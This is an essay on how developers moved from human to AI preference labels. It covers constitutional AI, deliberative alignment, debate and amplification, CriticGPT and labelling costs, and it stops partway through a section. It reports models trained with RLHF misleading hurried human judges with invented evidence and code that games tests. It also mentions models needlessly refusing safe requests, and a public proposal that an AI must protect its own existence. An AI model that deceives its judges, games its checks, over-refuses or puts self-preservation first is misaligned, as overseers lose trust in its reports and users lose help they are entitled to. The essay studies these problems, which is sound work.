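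The refusals came more from the mix of training examples than from human judgment. The team's first model trained on human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team fixed the data without relabelling it by adding a stock refusal as a bad answer to each example. Old human data is thus easier to fix than advocates of AI judges sometimes imply. However, the team discovered the fault only after a full round of reinforcement learning, whereas rules that feed directly into the reward penalise a needless refusal as soon as the policy produces one. The experiment therefore compares direct rewards with stored labels as much as it compares AI with people.

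Mu and colleagues also tested adding AI-applied rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. The policy became safer, and its needless refusals fell by about ten percentage points. The share of refusals in the desired style, with a brief apology and no lecture, rose from 0% to 75%. The researchers graded style with the same kind of yes-or-no questions used in training, so the 75% figure is probably too high. Even so, the new written standard largely overrode the old labels without anyone replacing them.

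Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how to write a standard for an AI judge. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI object that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Anthropic had found that much longer and more specific principles tended to work less well and generalise worse. The two views are compatible because the companies had different aims. Anthropic wanted a sentence that would cover cases nobody had listed, while OpenAI wanted a particular style of refusal and split its policy into small questions that a model could answer one at a time. Even the small questions required a capable judge. The smallest model OpenAI tried answered them correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

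Mu and colleagues concede that rules of this kind are hard to write for something like a good essay, and suggest leaving such qualities to a reward model trained on human preferences. The rules suit safety better, because safety policies change often and can be broken into statements that are true or false of an answer. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI both used AI judges for safety while people went on judging helpfulness. But wanting to spare workers from disturbing text would lead to the same division, so the division doesn't show which reason mattered more. Neither reason explains open chat datasets such as UltraFeedback, which mostly concerned the quality of ordinary answers and did not replace an older set of labels.

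### Teaching the model the text

In the methods described so far, only the judge reads the standard. The policy learns from scores, or from a reward model fitted to labels, and has to infer the standard from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticises RLHF and Constitutional AI for this. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

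OpenAI first trained o1 to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant safety policy in the model's instructions and collected answers whose reasoning referred to the policy. An AI reward model, also given the policy, filtered these examples. OpenAI removed the policy from the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the policy unprompted. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score the answers. Nobody labelled the answers by hand. In OpenAI's tests, o1 did better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training and at answering harmless requests. Changing the policy still requires new examples and more training, because the model has learned the old text, but it doesn't require annotators.

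Anthropic has moved in a similar direction with a new constitution, published on January 21, 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, put its length at over 35,000 tokens. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude draws on it to write training conversations and rank responses. AI preference judgments are therefore still based on a written document, as they were with the 16 principles in 2022.

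By 2026, Anthropic valued a written standard for more than avoiding relabelling. It said it had replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer explanation because it had come to believe that a model must understand why it should behave in certain ways to judge unfamiliar situations well. It kept firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases, such as help with biological weapons. The stated reason has little to do with quick revision, though the company does call the constitution a "living document" and expects to correct mistakes in it. A long explanation is also harder to revise piece by piece than a list, because changing one paragraph may alter how a model interprets the rest.

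### Who writes the standard, and who interprets it?

The people who write the principles gain influence that labellers used to share. Bai and colleagues chose their principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research and said that a wider group should develop later versions. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the selection reflected its own choices as a designer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five people at Anthropic as authors, alongside several Claude models and many unnamed contributors, and the company also consulted outside experts. Twenty or so crowdworkers following their own intuitions were hardly representative either, but their views entered the data without passing through a company's drafting process.

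Anthropic has tried letting the public write principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Some proposals contradicted each other, and one held that an AI must protect its own existence at all costs. Lawmaking deals with such problems through elections, courts and public records, and the paper points out that AI constitutions have no comparable safeguards.

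A written standard helps outsiders only if they can read it. In late 2025, according to Willison, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and published the official version some weeks later.

Even a public standard needs interpretation, and judges interpret it differently. In a study by He and colleagues, five open AI models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules based on principles from Claude's earlier constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, this happened in over 85% of conversations.

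These figures exaggerate the problem for training. Anthropic's principles asked which of two answers was better, whereas He and colleagues asked whether a single answer met an absolute demand. It is easier to judge which of two replies about a spreadsheet better recognizes a right to equality than whether one reply "clearly recognizes" it. He and colleagues also counted it as disagreement when only one of the five judges differed from the rest. Still, the models differed in how broadly they read the same words, so a developer that upgrades its AI judge may change how the standard is applied without changing its text. Telling the judges how to interpret a rule, such as narrowly or according to its purpose, generally reduced the disagreement, although the best instruction varied from rule to rule.

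Bai and colleagues warned that automating so much could mean "quite possibly obscuring" how decisions are made, and hoped that written reasoning would keep the process open to inspection. Their results give limited support to that hope. They found that many of the model's criticisms of its answers were inaccurate or overstated, although the revised answers were usually less harmful. Asking large models directly for a revision, without the criticism, worked about as well, so the written reasons may have had little to do with the improvement. The researchers also worried that developers who no longer need human feedback may release systems that people have not observed closely enough. OpenAI cautioned that rule-based rewards could reduce human oversight and amplify a judge's biases, and suggested combining them with human feedback.

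*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that Constitutional AI offers no good way to predict how a model will apply a vague principle in a new setting, beyond a general sense of what the words mean. It recommends adding human decisions on particular cases, drawn from varied contexts and cultures, as precedents that show what each principle requires. The 518 responses that OpenAI's researchers labelled to tune their judge already served this purpose on a modest scale. But such decisions are also human labels, and if the company changes a principle, someone has to check whether the old decisions still illustrate it.

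## Did the limits of human supervision drive the change?

The first motive for Constitutional AI (2022) was to use AI to help supervise other AI. The argument for this dates from 2018, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind asked how to train AI systems to do work that people cannot reliably check, a problem called scalable oversight. They reasoned that judging work is usually easier than doing it, and that AI help would let people judge more than they could alone. They also expected unaided human judgment to fail as models improved. If this concern drove the move to AI judges, developers should have switched first on the tasks that people found hardest to judge.

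### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge. The agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In one example, an agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and its opponent recommends Bali. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide on that last point without knowing everything about both places. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

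Irving and colleagues used counting problems to show how much a limited judge might be able to decide. Suppose an agent claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25, and correctly says that 15 of them are below 50. The error must then be in the upper half, where the agent is claiming 11 primes instead of 10. The opponent points to that half, the agent has to split it again, and after about seven rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, and check whether that number is prime. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

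The researchers offered this as an analogy and left debates between language models to later work. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier, not a human. Two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the classifier, which named the digit correctly 88.9% of the time after six pixels, up from 59.4% without the debate.

Iterated amplification relies on delegation. As Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies. If H is the person and X the model, X learns to reproduce the answers of

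Amplify^H(X)

which stands for H working with several copies of X. The improved X then makes a better assistant for harder questions. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, where ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions. They acknowledged that this did not show whether people could split up real tasks.

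*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar idea to reward models and called it recursive reward modelling. A person first trains simple agents with ordinary feedback, then uses them to help judge a more capable one. For example, if the more capable agent writes a fantasy novel, the simpler agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues noted that judging an answer may be no easier than producing it when the answer is just yes or no, though checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one. They left open whether the helping agents' mistakes would grow from one level of agents to the next.

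In all three proposals a person set the standard for judging, but none expected that person to do most of the judging. Irving and colleagues suggested that a reward model could judge most debates, to save human time. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the decisions of their stand-in for the person. Leike and colleagues expected the user's share of the work to shrink at every level as the user came to trust the assistants. Automated judging was therefore part of the theory from the start, although people were supposed to check the assistants before relying on them.

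### What AI help did for human judges in 2022

Four years later, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries and showed labellers up to eight of its criticisms (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Labellers found something wrong with 78% of the model-written summaries with this help and 54% without it. Labellers might simply have accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a hidden flaw. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they also wrote more useful criticisms of their own work.

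But a reward model usually learns from comparisons, and the help did much less for those. Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving labellers criticisms while they chose between two answers. Criticisms written by people made the labellers measurably more accurate, as judged by a panel of five others. Criticisms written by the model gave small gains that could have been noise, and the team dropped the experiment. So people's comparisons could be improved in 2022, but OpenAI's model could not yet do so reliably.

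Anthropic reported a more encouraging result that November, a month before Constitutional AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check those answers against experts' judgments or an existing answer key. In this study, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering exam questions from the MMLU test, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read.

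| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Timed story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Each task in the experiment had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. Some participants confidently accepted the assistant's false claims. Still, on both tasks the person and model together scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone, which counts against citing the limits of human supervision as a reason to remove people.

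### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that language models had already passed the point at which typical people could consistently evaluate their output without help. In response, they built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews another model's work, mostly computer code.

The researchers trained the critic model with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were asked to prefer bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code to provide the training labels. Because the contractors had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew what a good critique should mention.

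CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, raters preferred a model's critique to a person's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the results were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer invented problems.

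McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poor results mainly to their shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs. A company can address the first two reasons, which the researchers ranked higher, by paying for longer reviews or specialists. Only the difficulty of the bugs clearly reflects a limit of human ability, and they thought that some people could surely outperform the models.

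CriticGPT also found errors in data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. The team ran it on answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor read its critique and reviewed the answer, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The gap probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Even so, people had approved many flawed answers to everyday requests. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better labels led to a better policy, and warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

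### Can training teach a model to fool its judges?

Missed errors become more serious if training makes them harder to spot. A reward model may learn which answers persuade labellers, and a policy trained against it may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in small open models. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it in separate runs against two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded a second model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked code in a pilot study.

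The researchers then asked people to judge the models' work before and after training. Thirty-five people judged answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computing students judged programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong work.

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
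|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to similar judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. After training, the first model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The second wrote programs that were harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones.

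Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the experiment. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy saw only the beginning of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues reran training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. Wen and colleagues defended the restrictions as part of a realistic setting in which judges have limited information.

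The rerun did not repeat the human study or cover the programming task, where cuts to the text affected about a third of the problems. But it greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The original experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that training can produce errors that hurried people accept if the reward model cannot check the facts. Replacing the human labeller with an AI judge that sees only the question and the argument would not remove the problem, because that judge could not check the facts either.

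### Debate with real judges, 2025 and 2026

In later experiments, assistance for human judges had mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a pair of studies of people working with language models, compared assisted judges with people who simply consulted a strong model, and found no overall advantage from the assistance. The researchers also knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than people who simply consulted a modern frontier model. As models improve, it becomes harder for a person's checking to add anything.

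Debate did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The researchers designed the test so that neither human nor AI judges could already know the answers. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.028). Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this is no evidence that the benefit carried over. AI judges weaker than the debaters did not correct their judgments. In that setting, replacing the people with weaker AI judges would have lost the benefit of debate.

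*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports contrary evidence. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 assessed claims about the disease correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The AI judges may have had an advantage, because language models are trained on a lot of text about COVID-19.

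Some research on debate has moved away from helping people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way to produce training rewards, "not mainly as human assistance". It also cites tests of four oversight games, all of which, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### From assistant to replacement

The dates fit this explanation. The 2018 papers came four years before Constitutional AI, and the same people worked on both the theory and the systems. Christiano and Amodei helped write the 2020 summarisation paper, Christiano and Leike helped write the InstructGPT paper, and Amodei and Bowman helped write Constitutional AI. But researchers who expected human judgment to fall short still used human labels for years, so their worry cannot by itself explain why the change came when it did. The need for better models may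 account for the delay, since Saunders and colleagues thought in 2022 that models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work usefully.

The explanation is a weaker fit for what developers built. The theory was that AI should help a human judge, as CriticGPT did. The published recipes for InstructGPT, Constitutional AI, UltraFeedback, Llama 2 and Llama 3 used people or an AI model as the judge, and none relied on showing AI critiques to the people comparing answers. A developer worried mainly about human error would have had good reason to try that kind of help first, since in Bowman and colleagues' experiment people working with a model did better than people or the model alone.

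AI judges also did not spread first to the tasks that people found hardest. UltraFeedback mostly covered ordinary chat, which people could still assess, if imperfectly. Developers used GPT-4's scores to train models much weaker than GPT-4, whereas the 2018 papers dealt with judges weaker than the system being trained. Developers turned largely to automatic tests in mathematics and code, where checking was hardest. Meta's use of AI-generated data for long documents fits the explanation better, but the obstacle there was the amount of reading. Nobody had shown that people would misjudge the documents if they had enough time to read them.

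Most of the experiments also limited participants' time. Bowman and Wen marked their hurried participants against correct answers supplied by people who could read the stories without a time limit. These studies therefore show that quick human judgment is unreliable, which is a problem for a company that needs hundreds of thousands of labels. But the problem is partly cost, because human ability sets the limit only when more time and expertise would no longer help.

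### Did AI free people for harder work?

Supporters of the explanation can reply that AI judges didn't need to do the hardest work. If AI handled the easy comparisons, people would have more time for the difficult ones, and the supply of good supervision would grow. CriticGPT is an example of how this might work. When McAleese and colleagues sent contractors the answers whose critiques had scored highest, the contractors were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones.

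Some evidence supports the reply. OpenAI's researchers still labelled a few hundred responses by hand to tune their safety judge, and Meta kept human annotators for tool use. Companies also kept spending on human experts, which fits the reply but may have other causes.

Other evidence goes against this explanation. Most of the human comparisons for Llama 3 covered general English, and few covered reasoning and tools. Meta reported the number of comparisons rather than the hours spent on them, so its figures neither show nor rule out a shift towards fewer, slower judgments. Anthropic kept people judging helpfulness, which is not obviously harder than judging harmlessness. Most open developers who adopted GPT-4's scores had no large labelling workforce to reassign.

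## Did AI labels win because they were cheaper and faster?

For a developer with no labelling workforce, the simplest reason to use an AI judge is price. By 2023, researchers estimated that an AI preference label cost less than a tenth of the price of a human one, and the gap has since grown. AI labels also arrive sooner, because the developer doesn't have to negotiate a contract or wait for weekly deliveries. If price and speed drove the change, poorer teams should have switched first, and richer ones should have followed as the gap widened.

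### What one label costs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels on several tasks, including summaries of Reddit posts, and published the arithmetic behind their cost estimate. For each pair of summaries, the AI judge read about 830 tokens of instructions and text and wrote about 61 tokens of reasoning. It did this twice with the summaries in opposite orders, because the order can sway a model's choice. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, one label cost

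2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

or about $0.06. For human labels, the researchers used the prices of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged between $90 and $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words. The midpoint is about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label cost

304 × $0.11 / 50 = $0.67

At these rates, $100,000 would buy about 149,000 human labels or 1.67 million AI labels.

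Lee and colleagues paid neither price, because they worked at Google and used its PaLM 2 model as the judge, and they took their human labels from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published. Their comparison also left out the cost of training annotators, the difference between expert and crowdworker rates, and the work of setting up an AI judge. Including the first two would raise the human price. Setting up the judge also has a human labelling cost, since the researchers chose its instructions by checking its verdicts against 3,000 to 4,000 human labels for each task.

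Their method also had the judge read everything a second time, along with its own reasoning, before giving a verdict. A developer who paid separately for that second reading would spend about $0.11 per label, still only a sixth of the human price.

The price of a human label depends heavily on how a developer pays. *CrowdAgent* (2025), which describes a system for dividing labelling between people and models, compares several pricing schemes. One crowdsourcing platform charges $0.015 per item for simple tasks. Another scheme charges $0.11 for every 50 tokens. A third pays five people $15 an hour to spend ten seconds each on an item, which comes to $0.21 per item. The cheapest human label here costs a quarter as much as the AI label in Lee and colleagues' estimate, but that price is for simple tasks, and comparing two summaries is harder.

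Two earlier studies had found large savings. One of them, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, spring 2023), compared ChatGPT with crowdworkers at sorting tweets and news articles by topic, relevance and political stance. ChatGPT cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of what the crowdworkers cost. It also matched the labels of trained research assistants more often than the crowdworkers did, by about 25 percentage points on average. Lee and colleagues cite this result as a sign that AI might be able to supply preference labels, although sorting text into fixed categories is a different task from deciding which of two answers is better.

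The other study did collect preference labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers to everyday instructions, at a total cost of about $300 per 1,000 pairs. They then built a pool of 13 AI annotators from three OpenAI models and various prompts. The pool cost $12 per 1,000 pairs.

According to Lambert, by 2026 a human preference label cost at least $1, and sometimes over $10, while an AI label cost less than $0.01. At those prices, $100,000 buys at most 100,000 human labels or more than 10 million AI labels.

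| Estimate | What the judges labelled | Human price | AI price | Human price divided by AI price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues | Tweets and news articles, by category | About $0.09 | Under $0.003 | About 30 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Pairs of answers to instructions | $0.30 | $0.012 | 25 |
| Lee and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Lambert, for 2026 | Preference data in general | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 | Over 100 |

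These rows describe different kinds of work, so they don't measure a trend precisely. The higher human prices in 2026 probably reflect harder tasks more than higher wages, since Lambert describes the cost of human labour as roughly constant. Meanwhile, according to Lambert, AI models have become better at judging and cheaper for a given level of performance.

### What the cheap labels were for

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm as a simulator, in which researchers could try out training methods on AI labels and then use the best one with human labels to train the finished model. To imitate the inconsistency of real people, they reversed a quarter of the AI annotators' choices at random. This is statistically the same as replacing half the labels with coin tosses, so they had to pay for only the other half, which cut the price to $6 per 1,000 labels.

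They then trained the same small model on different sets of labels. Crowdworkers compared each version's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Labels used in training | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Human | 55% |
| GPT-4, with a single prompt | 50% |
| The AI pool, with added noise | 43% |

The cheapest labels did not improve the model. But ranking 11 models with them, including several trained by different methods, gave almost the same order as ranking with human labels (a correlation of 0.98). A researcher could therefore use the cheapest labels to find the best method and pay for human labels only once. GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did. The human labels probably had some advantage, because crowdworkers also judged the results.

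The human labels for this experiment cost $3,000, which many university groups could afford. But human evaluation cost another $242 per model, so a group that tested 50 versions of a method would spend about $12,000 on evaluation alone. This supports Lambert's view that AI labels spread RLHF by making experiments affordable for people "previously priced out".

### Six weeks with a labelling company

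Buying human labels also takes time. As Lambert describes the process, a developer first finds a labelling company with people available, then agrees with it on detailed instructions that cover unusual cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to book labellers weeks ahead. It can't easily postpone the work if its model isn't ready, because the labelling company has planned its workforce around the booking.

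The labels then arrive in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, deliveries last six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer can expect to throw away a larger share of those batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the labels improving its model.

That doesn't always happen. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a six-week purchase of human preference data at Hugging Face, the company behind Zephyr. The team was using human preferences for the first time and wasn't prepared well enough to get meaningful improvements from them. In the last weeks, it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. With an AI judge, the team could have stopped, fixed its models and started again when it was ready.

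Delays matter more when a developer wants on-policy data, meaning labels for the current model's own answers. The team must either pause training while people label those answers or continue training and receive labels for an outdated model. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning produced its best results after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. A model can therefore change substantially before the next batch of human labels arrives, which may take a week.

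Lee and colleagues point out that repeatedly fitting a new reward model to the latest policy's answers takes a lot of time. They give this as a reason to have an AI judge score answers directly during training.

People could not easily do that job. Each step in Dubois and colleagues' experiments used 512 answers, so a run of 40 to 80 steps produced about 20,000 to 41,000. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, a customer case study, describes an early project in which OpenAI needed about 5,000 human labels an hour, each within 30 minutes, to train GPT-2. At that rate, people would need four to eight hours to judge the answers from a two-hour run. A reward model fitted to human labels avoids this delay until it needs new labels.

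The case study also suggests that human labelling need not take weeks once a company has set it up. The study comes from a vendor promoting its service, but Meta's labellers also worked quickly, delivering nearly 250,000 comparisons in one weekly batch for Llama 2. A developer with enough money and experience can get many human labels quickly, but for a small team buying them for the first time, the contract and calibration may take up most of the schedule.

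Speed is a poor explanation for why the best-known open projects used AI labels, however, because they did not use on-policy data. *UltraFeedback* used GPT-4 to score answers from a pool of 17 models, including Bard, ChatGPT and several versions of Llama. Hugging Face then trained Zephyr on those scores without labelling any of Zephyr's own answers. People could have taken several months to label the same answers, and the labels would have been just as suitable for Zephyr.

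### Who could afford human labels?

Price explains these projects better. *UltraFeedback* reports that leading companies widely trained on feedback while open-source developers rarely did, mainly because they lacked data. Limited time and budgets made it hard to collect many human comparisons, "especially for open-source researchers". GPT-4's scores yielded 340,025 preference pairs. At Lee and colleagues' rate of $0.67 per comparison, the same number of human comparisons would have cost about $228,000, though ranking four answers at once would have cost less.

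Other developers could then use the labels for free. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how Hugging Face applied a process that "requires no human annotation" to Mistral 7B, a small open model.

They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. Then, for each UltraFeedback prompt, they paired the answer GPT-4 had scored highest on average with one of the other three, chosen at random, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Each experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

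Zephyr scored 7.34 out of ten on MT-Bench, while Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on human comparisons, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, another test of chat quality, Zephyr's win rate was slightly lower (90.6% against 92.7%). GPT-4 marked the answers in both tests and had also supplied Zephyr's training labels, which may have favoured Zephyr. The two models were also built on different base models, and Tunstall and colleagues did not train Zephyr for safety. The comparison therefore can't establish that AI labels were as good as human ones, but it did show small teams that they could build a competitive chatbot without buying any labels.

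Open developers could also get some human labels for free. Anthropic, for example, had published more than 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness. The UltraFeedback team considered the existing datasets too small or too narrow, but found them useful as a supplement. Adding three of them to GPT-4's scores raised the average accuracy of the team's reward model from 66.8% to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came on test questions from the same three sources. On a fourth dataset, not used in training, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. Open developers still lacked an affordable way to get new human labels for a broad range of tasks.

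Meta could afford human labels, and chose them for Llama 2 and again for Llama 3.1 a year later. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* estimates that the company paid about $8 million for Llama 2's preference data, out of a total project cost of $20 million to $45 million. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* gives a range of $6 million to $10 million, based on the price per comparison in known contracts. Eight million dollars is about $5.60 per comparison. At Lee and colleagues' rate of $0.06, the same number of AI labels would have cost about $85,000. That rate was for Reddit posts, and Meta's conversations were longer, so its AI labels would have cost more, but the company could still have saved millions.

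Observers disagree about how large an expense human data is for frontier laboratories. Interconnects suggests that it could still look cheap beside the cost of GPUs. ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that laboratories spend more on human data for the later stages of training than on computing. Price is a poor explanation for these companies' choices under either view, because they have little to gain by replacing human data if it is cheap, and they have been willing to pay for it if it is expensive.

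Price may still affect how laboratories divide labelling between people and AI. Interconnects predicts that companies will buy more GPUs instead of data whenever they can, and a laboratory might use human labels only for difficult tasks and AI labels for the rest. There are no public figures for the mix, so outsiders can't tell how much price influences it. But price alone doesn't explain why Anthropic used AI labels for safety and human labels for helpfulness in 2022.

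Lambert advises new teams to try AI feedback first, and says those that grow into larger operations are likely to add human feedback later. This also suggests that price matters most at the beginning. If AI labels had won simply by being cheaper, teams would have little reason to start buying human labels as they grew.

### Did any developer say that price decided it?

*UltraFeedback* makes the cost argument most clearly, presenting lower cost as one of two advantages of AI feedback. The other is that the labels improve as the judges become more capable. Tunstall and colleagues write that developers often collect human feedback "at enormous cost" and give Llama 2 Chat as an example. Lee and colleagues also begin by calling good human labels expensive, but they were reporting an experiment and did not explain how Google trained its products.

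Anthropic and OpenAI have both mentioned savings in time or money when describing their AI judges, but always alongside other reasons. In the accounts discussed so far, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta never name price as the deciding factor for a released model. This is only weak evidence that price wasn't decisive, since a company has little to gain from announcing that it replaced people to save money.

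Even the open developers did not simply choose the cheapest judge. GPT-3.5 cost much less than GPT-4 and was available first. Hugging Face trained Zephyr on conversations written by GPT-3.5, but used GPT-4's scores for the preference labels. According to Interconnects, AI judging went from "barely functional" with GPT-3.5 to stable with GPT-4, so a low price became useful only once the labels were good enough to train on.

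## Did AI judges become good enough to replace labellers?

A cheap label helps a developer only if it trains a good model. Lee and colleagues tested AI labels by training copies of one small Google model, some with human preference labels and some with AI ones. On two of three tasks, people liked the outputs of both groups about equally. If developers switched because AI judges had become this good, they should have switched after the judges improved, and the companies with the best judges should have switched first.

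### Human and AI labels for the same answers

The researchers began with pairs of answers that people had already compared for OpenAI and Anthropic. Some were summaries of Reddit posts, and others were replies in conversations that tested helpfulness or harmlessness. PaLM 2 L, the large version of Google's language model, then labelled the same pairs. The researchers fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small version. People then ranked the trained models' answers.

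| Which model did people prefer? | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-label model over the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human-label model over the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-label model over the human-label model | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The adjusted columns estimate what people would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. Training with human labels and training with AI labels both made summaries over a fifth longer, which accounts for much of their apparent improvement. The increase was about the same for both, so length hardly affects the comparison between them.

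The AI labels did better on harmlessness. Evaluators rated 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. But the human labels, which Anthropic had collected in early 2022, rewarded refusals. The test also counted refusals as harmless, so the results can't show whether either model became evasive.

Unlike most of the evidence, this experiment is controlled, but it covers only small models and fairly simple tasks. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences collection, but dropped it because neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after adjustment for length. Combining human and AI labels for the summaries did no better than using human labels alone.

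### Worse predictions, equally good models

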